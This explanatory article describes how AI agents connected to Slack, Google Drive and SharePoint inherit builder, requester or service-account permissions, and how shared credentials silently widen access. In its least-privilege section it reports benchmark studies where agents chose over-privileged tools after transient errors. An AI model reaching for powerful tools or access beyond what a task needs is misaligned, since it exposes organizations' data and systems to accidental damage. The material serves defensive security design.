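# Permission scoping for AI agents with write and delete access: how agent-owned accounts can silently expand reach

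## How an AI agent gets access to a company's systems

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by choosing steps and carrying them out in other software, such as searching a file store, posting a message or updating a customer record. Companies connect agents to the chat, file storage, code and databases that their staff already use. Permission scoping means limiting what an agent can read, change or delete in those systems. Each connection runs under an account, and that account's permissions limit the agent far more than the wording of its task does. An agent with a small job can therefore have very broad access without anyone having intended it.

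A connector, which OpenAI calls an "app", links an agent to another system so that it can read or act there. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* covers a product in which staff build agents and share them with colleagues. It lists Google Drive, Google Calendar, Slack and SharePoint among the available connectors. The builder is the person who sets up an agent and its connectors, and the requester is the person who asks the agent to do something in a given run. With a shared agent, the two are usually different people.

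Priya, an invented builder used as an example throughout, is a sales-operations manager who builds an agent to help with contract renewals. When a colleague asks when a customer's contract expires, the agent looks for the answer in Google Drive. Priya connects the agent to Drive with her own account and puts it in a Slack channel of 12 people. Those people are the agent's audience, meaning everyone who can give it a request. The agent needs only one folder of 300 files for this job, but Priya's account can open 40,000 files.

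OpenAI's product lets builders connect an agent through an end-user account, where each requester signs in, or an agent-owned account, where everyone who uses the agent shares one connection. An agent in Slack has to use the shared kind because Slack cannot pause a run while each requester signs in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). For shared connections, OpenAI recommends a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. Priya does not have one, but her own account works immediately.

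### Accounts, tokens and consent

An account is an identity that a system recognises and attaches permissions to. The older word is "principal". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability". Its glossary uses "protection group" for a principal that several individuals may use, which is a fair description of Priya's Drive connection.

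The same glossary distinguishes authentication from authorization, which people often confuse. Authentication verifies the identity of whoever makes a request, while authorization grants a principal access to certain information and so determines what the caller may do. Drive can correctly authenticate every call from Priya's agent, since the calls do come through her account, even when a colleague of hers typed the question.

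A credential is what a person or program presents to prove its identity, such as a password, key or token. A token is a string of characters that a system issues to a program to use in place of a password. In Slack, the token on a request determines both which permissions apply and who is making the request (Ussery, 2026, *Bot and user tokens explained*).

Most connectors to online services get their token through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes one version of this process for MCP, an open standard for how agents find and call tools in other systems. The agent's software first sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and points the software to an authorization server, which issues tokens. The software opens a browser page there, the person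 approves, and the authorization server returns a code that the software exchanges for an access token. It may also issue a refresh token, which the software can later exchange for new access tokens without asking the person again. A single approval can therefore still give the agent access to files months later. Access that stays valid between tasks until someone revokes it is called standing access.

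On that page, the person approves a set of scopes, which are the kinds of action the token permits, such as reading files or posting messages. Scopes limit a token and add nothing to what the user can already do, according to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* describes a token as having the same capabilities as its owner, less whatever the scopes exclude. A scope names a kind of action, but the account determines what that action applies to. A consent page that asks to "view your files" therefore reads the same for an account with 300 files as for one with 40,000.

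Access also depends on source permission, which is what the connected system lets an account open, change or delete. In Drive, this means the sharing settings on files and folders; in Slack, it includes channel membership. Ussery explains that a Slack app using a bot token receives events from channels to which someone has added the bot, while an app using a person's token can see every channel that person can see.

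Some connections skip the consent page. MCP makes authorization optional. Under the specification, when the agent's software connects to a tool over a local link on the same machine, the software should take credentials from its environment, typically a key that somebody stored there earlier. Whoever stored the key made the access decision, perhaps for a different program.

### One call, from request to result

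Suppose a colleague in Priya's channel asks when a customer's contract ends. The model receives the question, Priya's written instructions, and a list of tools, each with a name and a short description. It selects a tool that searches Drive and fills in the search terms before any system has checked anything.

The platform (the software that runs the agent) then checks whether the company's administrators and the builder have enabled that action. If they have, it attaches the token from Priya's connection and sends the request. Under MCP, every request must include the token, and the MCP server must check each time that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it only for that MCP server.

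Drive checks the action against the token's scope and the files against the permissions of Priya's account. The scope allows searching, so Drive returns the matches among the files she can open. The text goes back to the model, which may call more tools or post its answer in the channel. Slack's membership list then determines who can read the answer, and Drive's sharing settings no longer apply.

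HTTP error codes follow the distinction between authentication and authorization fairly closely. A missing, invalid or expired token produces a 401 response, which is confusingly labeled "Unauthorized". A valid token with too little scope or permission produces a 403. If the problem is scope, under MCP, software acting for a user should request the additional scopes along with the ones it already had. If the account itself lacks permission to open a file, renewed consent will not give the software access.

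Many connectors also include a tool server between the agent and the system holding the data. MCP forbids this server to pass along tokens that belong to someone else, so it needs its own credential for the data system, which checks the account behind that credential. If that account can access everything, a careful check at the tool server does little to limit what the agent can reach. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) therefore advises that every downstream system check roles and scope again on each call, rather than assume that an earlier component has done so.

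### The rule for when a call succeeds

An agent's call succeeds only if the platform enables the action, the token's scope covers it, and the account has permission on the item. OpenAI's security overview gives nearly the same list for its own agents, whose access to data depends in practice on source-system permissions, app scopes, the connectors and actions that administrators have enabled, and the authentication mode. The authentication mode sets which kind of account the agent uses, and therefore whose permissions on the item the connected system checks.

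All three conditions must hold, so the narrowest one sets the limit. The first two mostly restrict kinds of action, and usually only the third restricts particular items. Priya's platform and token both allow searching and reading in Drive, which is right for the job, but neither setting distinguishes the 300 renewal files from the other 39,700. The third condition could, but it depends on what Priya's account can open, and her account can open them all. The agent's reach is everything it can in fact read, change or delete through its connections. In Drive, its reach is the same as Priya's for every action that the platform and the token allow.

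This division of labour has exceptions. OpenAI lets builders constrain a connector, for example so that the agent can read only one specific Google Doc, and some GitHub tokens work only on named repositories. An approval prompt, where the platform asks a person before the agent changes anything, also belongs under the first condition.

The agent's written instructions are not part of the rule. Priya may well have told her agent to use only the renewals folder. That instruction influences which calls the model attempts, probably a good deal, but no system checks it when a call arrives. Microsoft lists relying on prompts instead of hard authorization boundaries among the common mistakes in setting up agents. The difference is easy to miss on screen because builders also type OpenAI's connector constraints in ordinary language. When a builder types a sentence in the constraint field rather than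 the instructions, the platform turns it into a rule, shows the builder the rule for review and applies it to calls.

### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

The standard answer to excess access, least privilege, also dates from 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone asks how a privilege was misused. The passage was still in use 42 years later, when Levchenko (2017) reproduced it in *Principles* for students in a computer security course.

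In practice, accounts often have more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that identities across several clouds used 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% of them over-privileged. The paper's own example is a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user connects the assistant with a classic access token that carries GitHub's broad repository scope, it gets some 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. A narrower token would be enough for the summary, but the user may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires write access. According to the paper, excess permissions persist because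 the people and programs that hold them never use most of them.

A nightly script that copies one folder copies that folder every night, whatever else its account can open. Its unused permissions do harm if a thief takes the credential or a programmer makes a mistake, and administrators have mostly accepted that risk. An agent has no fixed path. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) says that an app does only what its programmers coded, while an agent decides during the run what to call, and any text it reads can change that decision. Okta sells identity software for agents, so it has an interest in making the difference look large, but its point about run-time choice holds regardless of the product. The agent might next make any call that the three conditions allow, in a sequence that, as Microsoft notes, no single person approves step by step.

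Researchers have begun to measure how often agents use more power than they need. For *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job alone. They made the ordinary tools fail at first with temporary errors, such as a dropped connection. Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of tasks. The worst, the small open model Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed under 10%. Even the better models were affected by errors. GPT-5.2 turned to a powerful tool in 5 tasks without trying an ordinary one, in 13 after trying one, and in 35 after trying two. The tasks are artificial, and newer models may do better, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an office agent will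 open the wrong file. But the results show that temporary errors can lead an agent to use permissions that a script would have left unused, even without an attacker.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark to test how much instructions help. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's reporting manager. The ordinary HR tools can do this, but so can a tool that uses master credentials to rewrite the entry across all corporate directories. The study ran all 544 tasks on eight models, adding a least-privilege instruction, a label showing each tool's privilege level, or both. Using both worked best. In the strongest result, the share of tasks the agent completed without touching a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. That is a large gain from a few lines of text, but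 in nearly half the tasks the agent still used a powerful tool or failed to finish. The paper describes making privilege visible as a complement to enforcement, not a replacement for it.

It is harder to decide in advance what access an agent needs than what a script needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to the flexibility that makes agents useful. Nobody can be sure which tools and credentials a task will need, so developers are tempted to grant a broad set at the start. The paper proposes applying least privilege at several levels, including which tools an agent can see, which object or recipient a call names, and how much data comes back. Priya's agent is an easy case because its only job uses the same folder every day. An account that could open only that folder would have been enough.

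## Whose account the agent uses: the requester's, the builder's or its own

Priya's agent could sign in to Drive as the colleague who asked the question, as Priya herself, or as a service account created for the job. Drive checks the permissions of whichever account the agent uses, so the same question can return different files.

### How each account changes the rule

If the platform's settings and the token's scope are the same in all three setups, whether a call succeeds depends only on the account's permission on the item.

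With an end-user account, the agent signs in as the requester and the connected system checks the requester's permissions, so the agent's reach varies by requester. With a builder's account, the agent signs in as the builder, and with a service account, it signs in under an identity that belongs to no person. In both cases the agent uses the same account for every requester, which OpenAI calls an "agent-owned account". The connected system then doesn't check the requester's permissions, and it receives the requester's identity only if the platform passes it on. Anyone allowed to use the agent can therefore reach files through it that they have no permission to open themselves.

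| Account | Whose permissions Drive checks | What a colleague can get through the agent | Name in Drive's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user account | The requester's | Files that colleague can already open | The requester |
| Builder's account | Priya's | Any of Priya's 40,000 files | Priya |
| Service account | The service account's | Whatever someone has shared with it, such as the 300 renewal files | The service account |

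Glean's *Agent identity* describes the end-user and service-account setups in one workplace product. By default, agents run as the person who invokes them, and their edits look the same as that person's own in the connected system's log. For a service account, an administrator creates a credential in the connected system, decides what it can open, and registers it with Glean. A builder then attaches it to an agent. The agent's actions appear under its own name, and Glean separately records which person or schedule started the run.

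An agent can use a different account for each tool. In one of Glean's examples, an agent responding to an outage reads logs and opens a GitHub pull request (a proposed code change) under its own accounts, and a person reviews and merges the change. Priya's agent might use a service account for Slack and her own account for Drive, and it would still be able to reach everything in Drive that she can.

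### OpenAI's two options

OpenAI launched workspace agents as a research preview on 22 April 2026 and has since made them generally available, according to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). Builders choose the type of account separately for each app. They may well pick the shared connection so that colleagues don't have to log in, without thinking about whose files those colleagues will then search.

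The name "agent-owned" can mislead because it suggests an account that belongs to the agent. OpenAI's help page uses it for any shared connection. The page's general instructions recommend a service account "when possible" and warn builders against using personal accounts unless they understand the risks. The stricter Slack instructions tell builders to always use a service account, because a personal one can expose the builder's data to anyone who invokes the agent. For builders who use a personal account anyway, which the product allows, the page suggests keeping the agent in a trusted channel of company employees and limiting what the connection can do.

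The administrator's settings have the same ambiguity. One permission lets members publish agents with "agent-owned connections", which OpenAI defines as "personal or shared authenticated connections". OpenAI clearly warns that anyone who can use such an agent may be able to read data or take actions as its creator. But an administrator relying on the label could think she is approving only service accounts, when she is also approving agents like Priya's. OpenAI describes no separate setting for personal connections.

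"Personal connection" is also ambiguous. In the Slack instructions it means a connection that the builder has to replace with a shared one, but in the administrator's warning it means the builder's own login, shared with everyone. You can find out what a connection can reach by checking which account someone signed in with when they set it up.

Many builders will not have a service account. OpenAI's announcement quotes an engineer at Rippling, a software company, who says a sales consultant there built an agent without an engineering team, and that it now posts deal briefs in the team's Slack room. OpenAI reasonably presents this ease as the attraction. In Glean's product, though, administrators create service credentials, and a sales consultant elsewhere may also need to ask IT for a service account.

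### What changes when the agent moves into Slack

Slack cannot pause a run for a user to sign in, so an agent there needs shared connections. OpenAI applies the same requirement to "other non-interactive surfaces". The requirement covers every app the agent uses. If an agent uses Drive, Google Calendar and SharePoint, its builder has to make all three connections shared before the agent will work in a Slack channel.

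Suppose Priya had first built her agent in ChatGPT with end-user accounts. A colleague who asked about a contract would get an answer drawn only from files he could open. Priya then adds a Slack channel to make the agent easier to find. She has to switch the Drive connection from end-user accounts, and she uses her own account. When the colleague asks the same question in Slack, the agent searches her files. By adding the channel, Priya has unknowingly changed whose authority the agent uses.

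OpenAI sets the authentication type per app connection rather than per channel, so the switch presumably also affects people who keep using the agent in ChatGPT. Priya could avoid that by duplicating the agent and connecting only the copy to Slack.

The number of people who can use the agent can grow at the same time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack*, a builder can have an agent answer messages in public channels automatically, without anyone mentioning its name. In companies that run several Slack workspaces on the Enterprise Grid plan, users can invoke any agent in a workspace they belong to. According to the same page, ChatGPT follows Slack's permissions and searches only the Slack messages and files that "you already have access to". That limit applies to Slack's own content, whereas the agent reads a contract in Drive through the Drive connection, with the access of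 whichever account that connection uses.

Gumloop, which also sells agents that work in Slack, handles the sign-in problem differently. It normally requires everyone who messages an agent to have a Gumloop account, and the agent runs on that person's credentials. People sign up beforehand, so the run doesn't have to pause. But colleagues without an account can't use the agent, so Gumloop lets enterprise customers lift the requirement for chosen agents, such as an HR agent for staff who never log in to Gumloop, and those requests run on a service account that the organization shares.

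In Slack channels, Anthropic's Claude uses service accounts that administrators set up, while in direct messages it uses the person's own Claude account and personal connectors. The same employee can therefore get different answers to the same question in a channel and in a direct message. By default, anyone in a connected workspace can invoke Claude in channels, even without a Claude account.

OpenAI's rule is thus a design choice, and a defensible one, because requiring every colleague to connect every app in advance would rule out much of the casual use that makes an agent in a channel worth having. But the rule means that builders who want their agent in Slack must share an account, and the quickest one to share is their own.

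### The builder's credentials in Copilot Studio

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no code, builders select "End user credentials" or "Maker-provided credentials" for a tool. "Maker" is Microsoft's word for the builder. According to Microsoft's security blog, when an agent uses the maker's personal login, every user of the agent inherits the maker's permissions.

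Sometimes the builder wants users to act through the builder's account. Pentyala (2025) built an agent that registers people in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database. A user asks to register and fills in a form, and the agent creates the record through the builder's connection and replies with its ID. The people registering don't need their own access to the database, and giving it to them would be worse. When Pentyala published the agent, Copilot Studio displayed a message that anyone he shared it with "can use the original author's credentials to access information" or complete a task. This tool can only create registrations, so it gives users little of the builder's access. A tool that searched the database through the same connection would give them much more.

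Microsoft advises builders to use their own credentials for low-risk cases and the requester's where only certain people should see the data. Its low-risk examples are a weather forecast and the support team's phone number for a postal code. The advice is easy to apply to a weather service, which holds nothing a requester shouldn't see, but harder to apply to a file store. An account that can open 40,000 files is still a risk even if Priya expects people to ask the agent only low-risk questions, such as "When does this contract expire?"

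### Which tools start with the builder's account

Sources conflict on whose credentials Copilot Studio uses by default. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart of the security company BeyondTrust says that the product defaults to the creator's credentials for a tool's connection. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* says that this is "often" the default. Microsoft's security blog says in the same passage both that builders may leave author authentication on because certain tools default to it, and that tools use end-user credentials by default.

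The product documentation settles most of this, because the answer depends on the tool:

- **Connectors and flows** start with end-user credentials. According to Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools*, the builder has to open the tool's details and select the other option. Copilot Studio then runs a security scan that Microsoft says will warn the builder about the change before publication.
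- **Computer use**, a tool with which an agent operates a Windows computer by mouse and keyboard, starts with the builder's credentials. Microsoft warns that anyone using a shared agent with this setting can act with the author's access on that machine.
- **Event triggers**, which start an agent when a file appears or a set time passes, can use only the builder's credentials, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*. A newer kind of trigger, in preview since July 2026, is the exception.

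Maxwell-Stewart's statement is therefore wrong for ordinary connectors, including those to SharePoint and Outlook, but right for computer use. However, Microsoft wrote the computer-use page while the tool was in preview, and the default may have changed since. The tool became generally available on 13 May 2026, according to *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available* (Lazrek, 2026). Some of the confusion may also come from Microsoft's instructions for administrators, which say that both kinds of credentials are "enabled" by default. This means that builders may pick either kind, but it doesn't determine which one a new tool starts with.

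Builders also abandon a safe default when it gets in the way. A post on the blog It Ain't Boring describes a tool set to end-user credentials that kept asking for a connection to be verified, although the connection looked fine. After several attempts, the blogger switched to maker-provided credentials and "it just worked", without quite understanding why. A builder in that position sees sharing their login as a bug fix, and the warning at publication comes later, when the agent finally works and the builder wants to release it.

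Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* explains that builders see a separate warning about triggers before publishing, but can still publish. The warning appears because users without their own authorization might reach data and systems they shouldn't.

### What administrators can block

Administrators can stop builders from supplying the credentials an agent uses. Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) dates the control's preview to September 2025 and its general release to August 2026. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio, an IT company, the general release is on 25 August and the block is off by default.

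The block applies to an environment, the container in which a company keeps a group of agents and their data. Once an administrator turns it on, every tool of every agent there needs the requester's credentials, including agents that people already use. Microsoft says these existing agents ask for a sign-in in new conversations. Someone who lacks permission in the connected system can no longer gain access through the agent. The block also covers stored credentials, such as API keys, and automated workflows that an agent calls.

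Microsoft's block on stored credentials, as the company describes it, makes no exception for a service account with access to only one folder, so it also penalizes companies that have carefully limited their agents' access. OpenAI's publishing permission has the opposite problem, since allowing service accounts also allows personal ones. Both companies let administrators choose between the requester's account and a shared one, but neither setting separates a builder's personal login from an account made for the job, a distinction that OpenAI's own advice depends on.

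Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a narrower control that stops people from sharing an agent if it relies on the builder's credentials, but still lets builders experiment in private. Microsoft planned a preview for July 2026 and general release for September. Companies can check their own agents with searches that Microsoft publishes for Defender, its security monitoring product, including one that lists published agents using the author's login.

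### A scheduled run with no requester

Suppose Priya's agent posts a list of expiring contracts in the channel every Monday at eight. Nobody has asked for the list, so there seems to be no end user whose account the agent could use. It could use a service account. It could also use Priya's account, but Drive's log would then show her opening contracts even when she is on holiday. Everyone in the channel can read the list, including people who would never have thought to ask for it.

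Copilot Studio has long required agents that run on their own to use the builder's account. Microsoft says the trigger and every action that needs authentication must use the builder's credentials. An administrator who blocks those credentials to prevent shared logins will also stop scheduled and background agents, such as one that produces a Monday report, because each tool call then needs a live sign-in.

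A scheduled run can still use an end-user account if someone signs in beforehand and the platform keeps the token. Glean's default setup works this way, and Glean warns that unattended runs fail silently when the token expires. Microsoft has started to offer something similar, with triggers that run in the background on end-user credentials. According to a notice reproduced by itelio, the preview date for these triggers is 30 July 2026, and older triggers will continue as before. Microsoft's *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026) puts the general release of sharing for such agents in January 2027.

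The definition still applies here with a small adjustment: the requester is the person for whom the agent runs, whether or not that person is present. The connected system still checks that person's permissions, but the agent now has standing access and can act without the person's attention, even while they are asleep. Event triggers complicate the definition further. Copilot Studio passes details of the event to the agent as a message, so anyone who can cause the event, perhaps by sending an email, has some influence over the run without being its requester.

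### An intern asks in Slack

An intern joins Priya's channel and asks what discount a large customer received. The contract is in the renewals folder, which the company has not shared with interns. The intern then asks about salary bands, which are in a spreadsheet somebody once shared with Priya.

If the agent runs on Priya's account, Drive returns both files. Her instructions may lead the model to decline the salary question, but Drive's permissions don't block access to the salary file. If the agent runs on a service account limited to the renewals folder, the intern gets the discount but cannot get the salaries. If it runs on the intern's own account, as a Gumloop agent normally would, Drive returns neither file.

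The service account prevents that accident, but whoever added the intern to the channel also gave the intern access to 300 contracts, perhaps without noticing. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, which describes the service-account model for Claude in shared channels, says that without personal credentials a channel can never become "a side door into someone's private documents". The claim is fair for Priya's salary spreadsheet, as long as nobody shares it with the service account, but it doesn't mean that everyone in the channel should see what the account can open. Anthropic lets administrators set connections for each channel, for example by confining customer records to one private channel, but this only helps if someone monitors who joins.

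An agent's users can also include people outside the company's staff. BeyondTrust gives the example of a bot that answers questions about Jira, a work-tracking system, for anyone in a company's Slack. That may include guest subcontractors who normally see only a few channels. If the bot uses its builder's login, those guests can query Jira with an employee's access.

An end-user account does not protect the channel completely. If a senior colleague asks the agent about the discount in the channel, Drive checks the colleague's permissions and returns the contract, and the intern can read the agent's answer.

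If Priya's connection had allowed editing, the intern could also have asked the agent to change the contract. OpenAI's agents ask for approval before write actions by default, but Drive would record the edit as Priya's.

### A builder who changes jobs

Priya moves to finance, and IT updates her Drive access. If the agent runs on end-user accounts, her colleagues notice no change, because her permissions only affected her own requests. If it runs on a service account, its reach also stays the same. Glean advertises this as a benefit, noting that an agent with its own credentials keeps working through holidays, role changes and password resets.

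If the agent runs on Priya's account, its access changes with hers, even though nobody has edited the agent. She may lose access to the renewals folder, and the agent will then stop doing its job. She will probably gain access to finance folders, and people in the sales channel can then use the agent to search them.

Handing the agent to a successor may not fix this. OpenAI lets an owner allow colleagues to edit an agent, including its instructions, and publish new versions. But according to OpenAI's help page, some app accounts remain tied to the owner, and only the owner can add or update the agent's apps while it is live in Slack. Editors also cannot transfer ownership to themselves. Priya's successor could therefore change what the agent does while it still calls Drive under Priya's name. If Priya leaves the company without transferring ownership, the agent becomes what Microsoft calls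 an orphaned agent, one with no active owner.

Before she moves, Priya can replace her Drive connection with a service account or transfer the agent to someone who will do so. But she has to remember that the agent uses her connection, and she has little reason to check while the agent keeps answering questions.

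## What connecting a chat or file-storage tool grants by default

A builder who connects a tool usually approves one screen and starts testing. The agent's initial access depends on how the vendor set up tokens, scopes and starting permissions, which differ a good deal between Slack, Google Drive and SharePoint. Some connections start with no access and gain it one folder at a time, while others can reach everything the account can open as soon as somebody clicks "approve".

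### Bot tokens and user tokens in Slack

A Slack app can hold a bot token, which covers channels someone has added the app to, or a user token, which covers whatever one workspace member can see. Ussery recommends bot tokens for most features, partly because they keep working when the person who installed the app leaves, whereas an app built on user tokens breaks when the company deactivates that person's account.

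Slack grants each scope to either a bot token or a user token, and the same scope can give the two different access. Slack's *channels:history scope* describes permission to read messages in public channels that the app "has been added to". That is accurate for a bot token, but according to Slack, a user token with the same scope can read the history of any public channel. An administrator who reads only the one-line description would underestimate what the user token can read.

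An agent can often work without the history scopes, though with less context. According to Sentry's *Slack Permission Updates FAQ 2026*, the company, which makes software for tracking errors in code, now requests them so its agent can read the thread around a question. Sentry made the scopes optional, and without them the agent answers using only the message that prompted it.

Searching has its own scopes, which Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* sets out:

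| Scope | What the app can search | Token | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| search:read.public | Messages in public channels | Bot or user | An administrator |
| search:read.private | Messages in private channels | User only | An administrator and the user |
| search:read.mpim | Group direct messages | User only | An administrator and the user |
| search:read.im | Direct messages | User only | An administrator and the user |
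| search:read.files | Files in the conversations that the other scopes cover | Bot or user | Depends on the conversation |

The administrator first installs the app with a given scope, and each user then decides whether to grant that scope for their own conversations. If the administrator installs the app with only the scopes for public channels and direct messages, users can give it access to their direct messages but not their private channels. Users can withdraw their consent later, according to Slack's *search:read.private scope*.

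Slack's *search:read.public scope* lets a bot find messages in public channels it hasn't joined. The person asking doesn't need to have joined them either, only to be a member of the workspace. That person could already open those channels and read the messages without the agent. But people post in public channels on the assumption that nobody outside the team will look, and an agent that searches on every question makes that assumption less safe.

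A Slack bot can normally search only in reply to someone, because each search with a bot token also needs a short code that Slack supplies when someone writes to the app or mentions it. Searches with a user token don't need the code.

Slack also limits search results according to where someone asks. A search from a public channel returns only public material, even if the requester has given the app access to private channels. A search from a private channel returns that channel's messages and public ones, and a search from a channel shared with another company returns only what is in that channel. With end-user accounts alone, a senior colleague could ask a question in a channel and an intern could read an answer containing material the intern may not see. Slack can limit the answer to what its readers may see because it has the channel's member list, whereas Drive has only the identity of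 the requesting account. These limits don't apply when an outside service searches Slack with a user token, because there is no channel to match the results to.

### Claude in Slack before anyone adds a connector

Claude Tag, Anthropic's name for Claude working inside a Slack workspace, was still in public beta in December 2026. Installing it doesn't add it to any channel. Once a member adds it to one, Claude can read and post there, and it can search the workspace's public channels by keyword, including channels it isn't in. According to Anthropic, it can't read a channel's full history until someone adds it to that channel. It can also search the web, but it can't access the company's other systems until an administrator connects them.

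Claude can join public Slack channels without a typed invitation. If someone asks Claude in a direct message to draft a post for a public channel and then approves the draft, Claude posts it and joins that channel. Claude also suggests channels, with a button to add it, and administrators can set name patterns so that it joins new public channels automatically. Slack's audit log records all of these as the Claude app joining, with no inviter shown. Anthropic tells Slack administrators that an unexplained join means either a member pressed one of the buttons or a channel name matched a pattern, but the log doesn't show which. Private channels always need an invitation.

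Everyone in the workspace can use Claude by default, but Anthropic keeps it switched off in any channel that includes a Slack guest or is shared with another company. On the Team plan, an administrator can turn on a switch that limits Claude to people with an account in the organization. On the Enterprise plan, the switch also checks each person's role, but every built-in role permits Claude, so unless the administrator creates custom roles, the switch excludes only people who have no connected account.

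Claude can also answer direct messages under its own identity instead of the requester's account. It does this for a limited time when a member without a Claude account writes to it privately. During that time, it can use the same connectors as in a new channel created by that member. A new employee who has joined no channels could therefore use, through Claude, whatever the company has connected for the whole workspace.

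Claude's workspace search still covers all public channels by default. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* listed limiting this search among the missing controls, but by December an owner could limit it to channels Claude is in. Anthropic considers the broader default right for most organizations because a narrower search misses context that people expect Claude to have.

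The most important default applies to the first credential for a service. According to Anthropic, if an administrator adds it on the general connectors page, it is on in every workspace and channel at once. Suppose an administrator at Priya's company wants Claude to read Drive for the 12 people in the renewals channel and connects it from that page. Anyone who can write to Claude in any channel can then search that account's files. If she had used the channel's own page, the credential would have applied only there. A second credential for the same service starts switched off everywhere, so the broad default applies when an administrator has the least experience with the product.

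Anthropic says a connector has no setting for which folders, pages or projects Claude can reach inside a tool. Administrators can restrict which web addresses a credential works on and which kinds of request Claude may send, for example allowing reads but not deletions. Those rules don't determine which records come back, so an administrator who wants to limit the records has to restrict the account.

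### Google Drive, whole or by the file

Google offers developers several scopes for Drive. The broadest lets an app do whatever the account's owner can do in Drive, including sharing files with other people. A read-only version lets the app see and download everything the owner can open. The drive.file scope covers only files that the owner creates with the app or opens with it, typically through a file picker.

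Google pushes developers toward the drive.file scope. It classes the two broad scopes as "restricted", so a public app that requests either one must pass a stricter review, plus a security assessment if the developer stores the data on servers or transmits it through them. In *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, Google tells developers whose apps only upload, download or delete particular files not to request a broad scope.

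Unlike most scopes, which restrict kinds of action, drive.file restricts which files an app can open. If Priya's agent used it, she would pick the 300 renewal files and the token would open only those, although her account can open 40,000. But her agent has to search, and when a new contract arrives next month, the agent presumably couldn't find it until someone picked that file too. Google accepts the broad read-only scope when choosing files one by one doesn't suit what the app does, and an agent that answers questions from a whole file store could reasonably claim that exception.

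Priya doesn't choose the scopes. The connector's developer decides which ones to request, and the builder can usually only accept or decline. When an administrator connects Claude to Drive through Google's sign-in page, Anthropic says its form has "no scopes to choose". The administrator can still choose which account to sign in with.

### One service account that can act as anyone

Google Workspace, the business version of Google's products, has a much broader arrangement called domain-wide delegation, which lets a service account act as any user in the company. An administrator creates the service account in Google Cloud, and a super administrator then approves it for the whole company and lists the scopes it may use. After that, software with the account's credential can request a token for any employee by giving that person's email address. The employee sees no consent page and may not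 know about the request.

Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* says that scopes restrict the types of data a service account can access but not which users it can impersonate. If a company approves only read access to Drive, the service account cannot read anyone's mail, but it can read the finance director's Drive files as well as an intern's.

Google advises against domain-wide delegation where using a service account directly or getting ordinary user consent would work. Companies that need delegation should keep the service account in its own Cloud project with few editors, since anyone who controls a powerful service account can use its access. Delegation has to be turned on deliberately, and Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* lists super administrator rights as a prerequisite, so Priya could not set it up for her agent.

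An administrator who is trying to be careful can still give Claude broad access. The usual advice is to use a service account rather than a person's login, because a service account that acts only as itself can open only what people have shared with it. Anthropic's *Connect Google Drive, Calendar, and Gmail* offers a service-account key as an alternative to signing in, but says that the account needs domain-wide delegation to reach Drive, Calendar and Gmail data, which lets it act as other users in the company. The administrator enters the address of the user to impersonate in a form. If that address is Priya's, Claude can read her 40,000 files again. If it belongs to a narrow account made for Claude, Claude's reach is narrow in ordinary use. But the address controls only which user Claude's connector asks for, and Google would accept the same key for anybody else in the company. The form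 also has an optional field for scopes. If it is left empty, the connector requests a general Google Cloud scope, so an administrator who wants read-only access to Drive has to enter that scope.

Vendors use delegation so that employees don't have to sign in. Sim, which makes a tool for building agent workflows, gives the example of a workflow that acts as each employee in turn and copies the text of their Google Docs into one shared knowledge base. The knowledge base has its own access rules, so Drive's sharing settings don't protect the copies, even if only one person could open the original. ChatGPT's administrator-managed connection to Drive is more limited. According to OpenAI, the customer creates a service account with read-only access that acts on behalf of an administrator's account, then selects which files to sync and who may use the connection.

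### A dedicated user that starts empty

The simplest way to give an agent access to a single folder is to create a Google account for the agent and share the folder with that account. Anthropic recommends this for its Google sign-in, with an address such as claude@ followed by the company's domain. The new account has no access until people share specific folders and calendars with it, and Google's audit log records its activity under its own name.

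"No access" is slightly too strong. A user inside the company's domain can presumably also open whatever staff have shared with the whole company, which in some companies is a great deal. But the starting point is still far lower than with domain-wide delegation, or with Priya's own login and a broad scope:

| How the agent connects to Drive | What it can reach right after setup | How to confine it to the 300 renewal files |
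|---|---|---|
| Priya signs in, broad scope | All 40,000 files her account can open | Constrain it on the agent platform, if the platform can do that, or use another account |
| Priya signs in, drive.file scope | Files she chooses or creates with the app | Choose the 300 files, and each new one |
| Service account with domain-wide delegation | Any employee's files, for the approved kinds of action | Google's scopes cannot do this |
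| Dedicated user | Whatever the whole company can open | Share only the renewals folder with it |

The dedicated user limits the agent's access even when the connector requests a broad scope, because the account can open few files or channels. The missing scope menu in Claude's form therefore matters less than it first seems.

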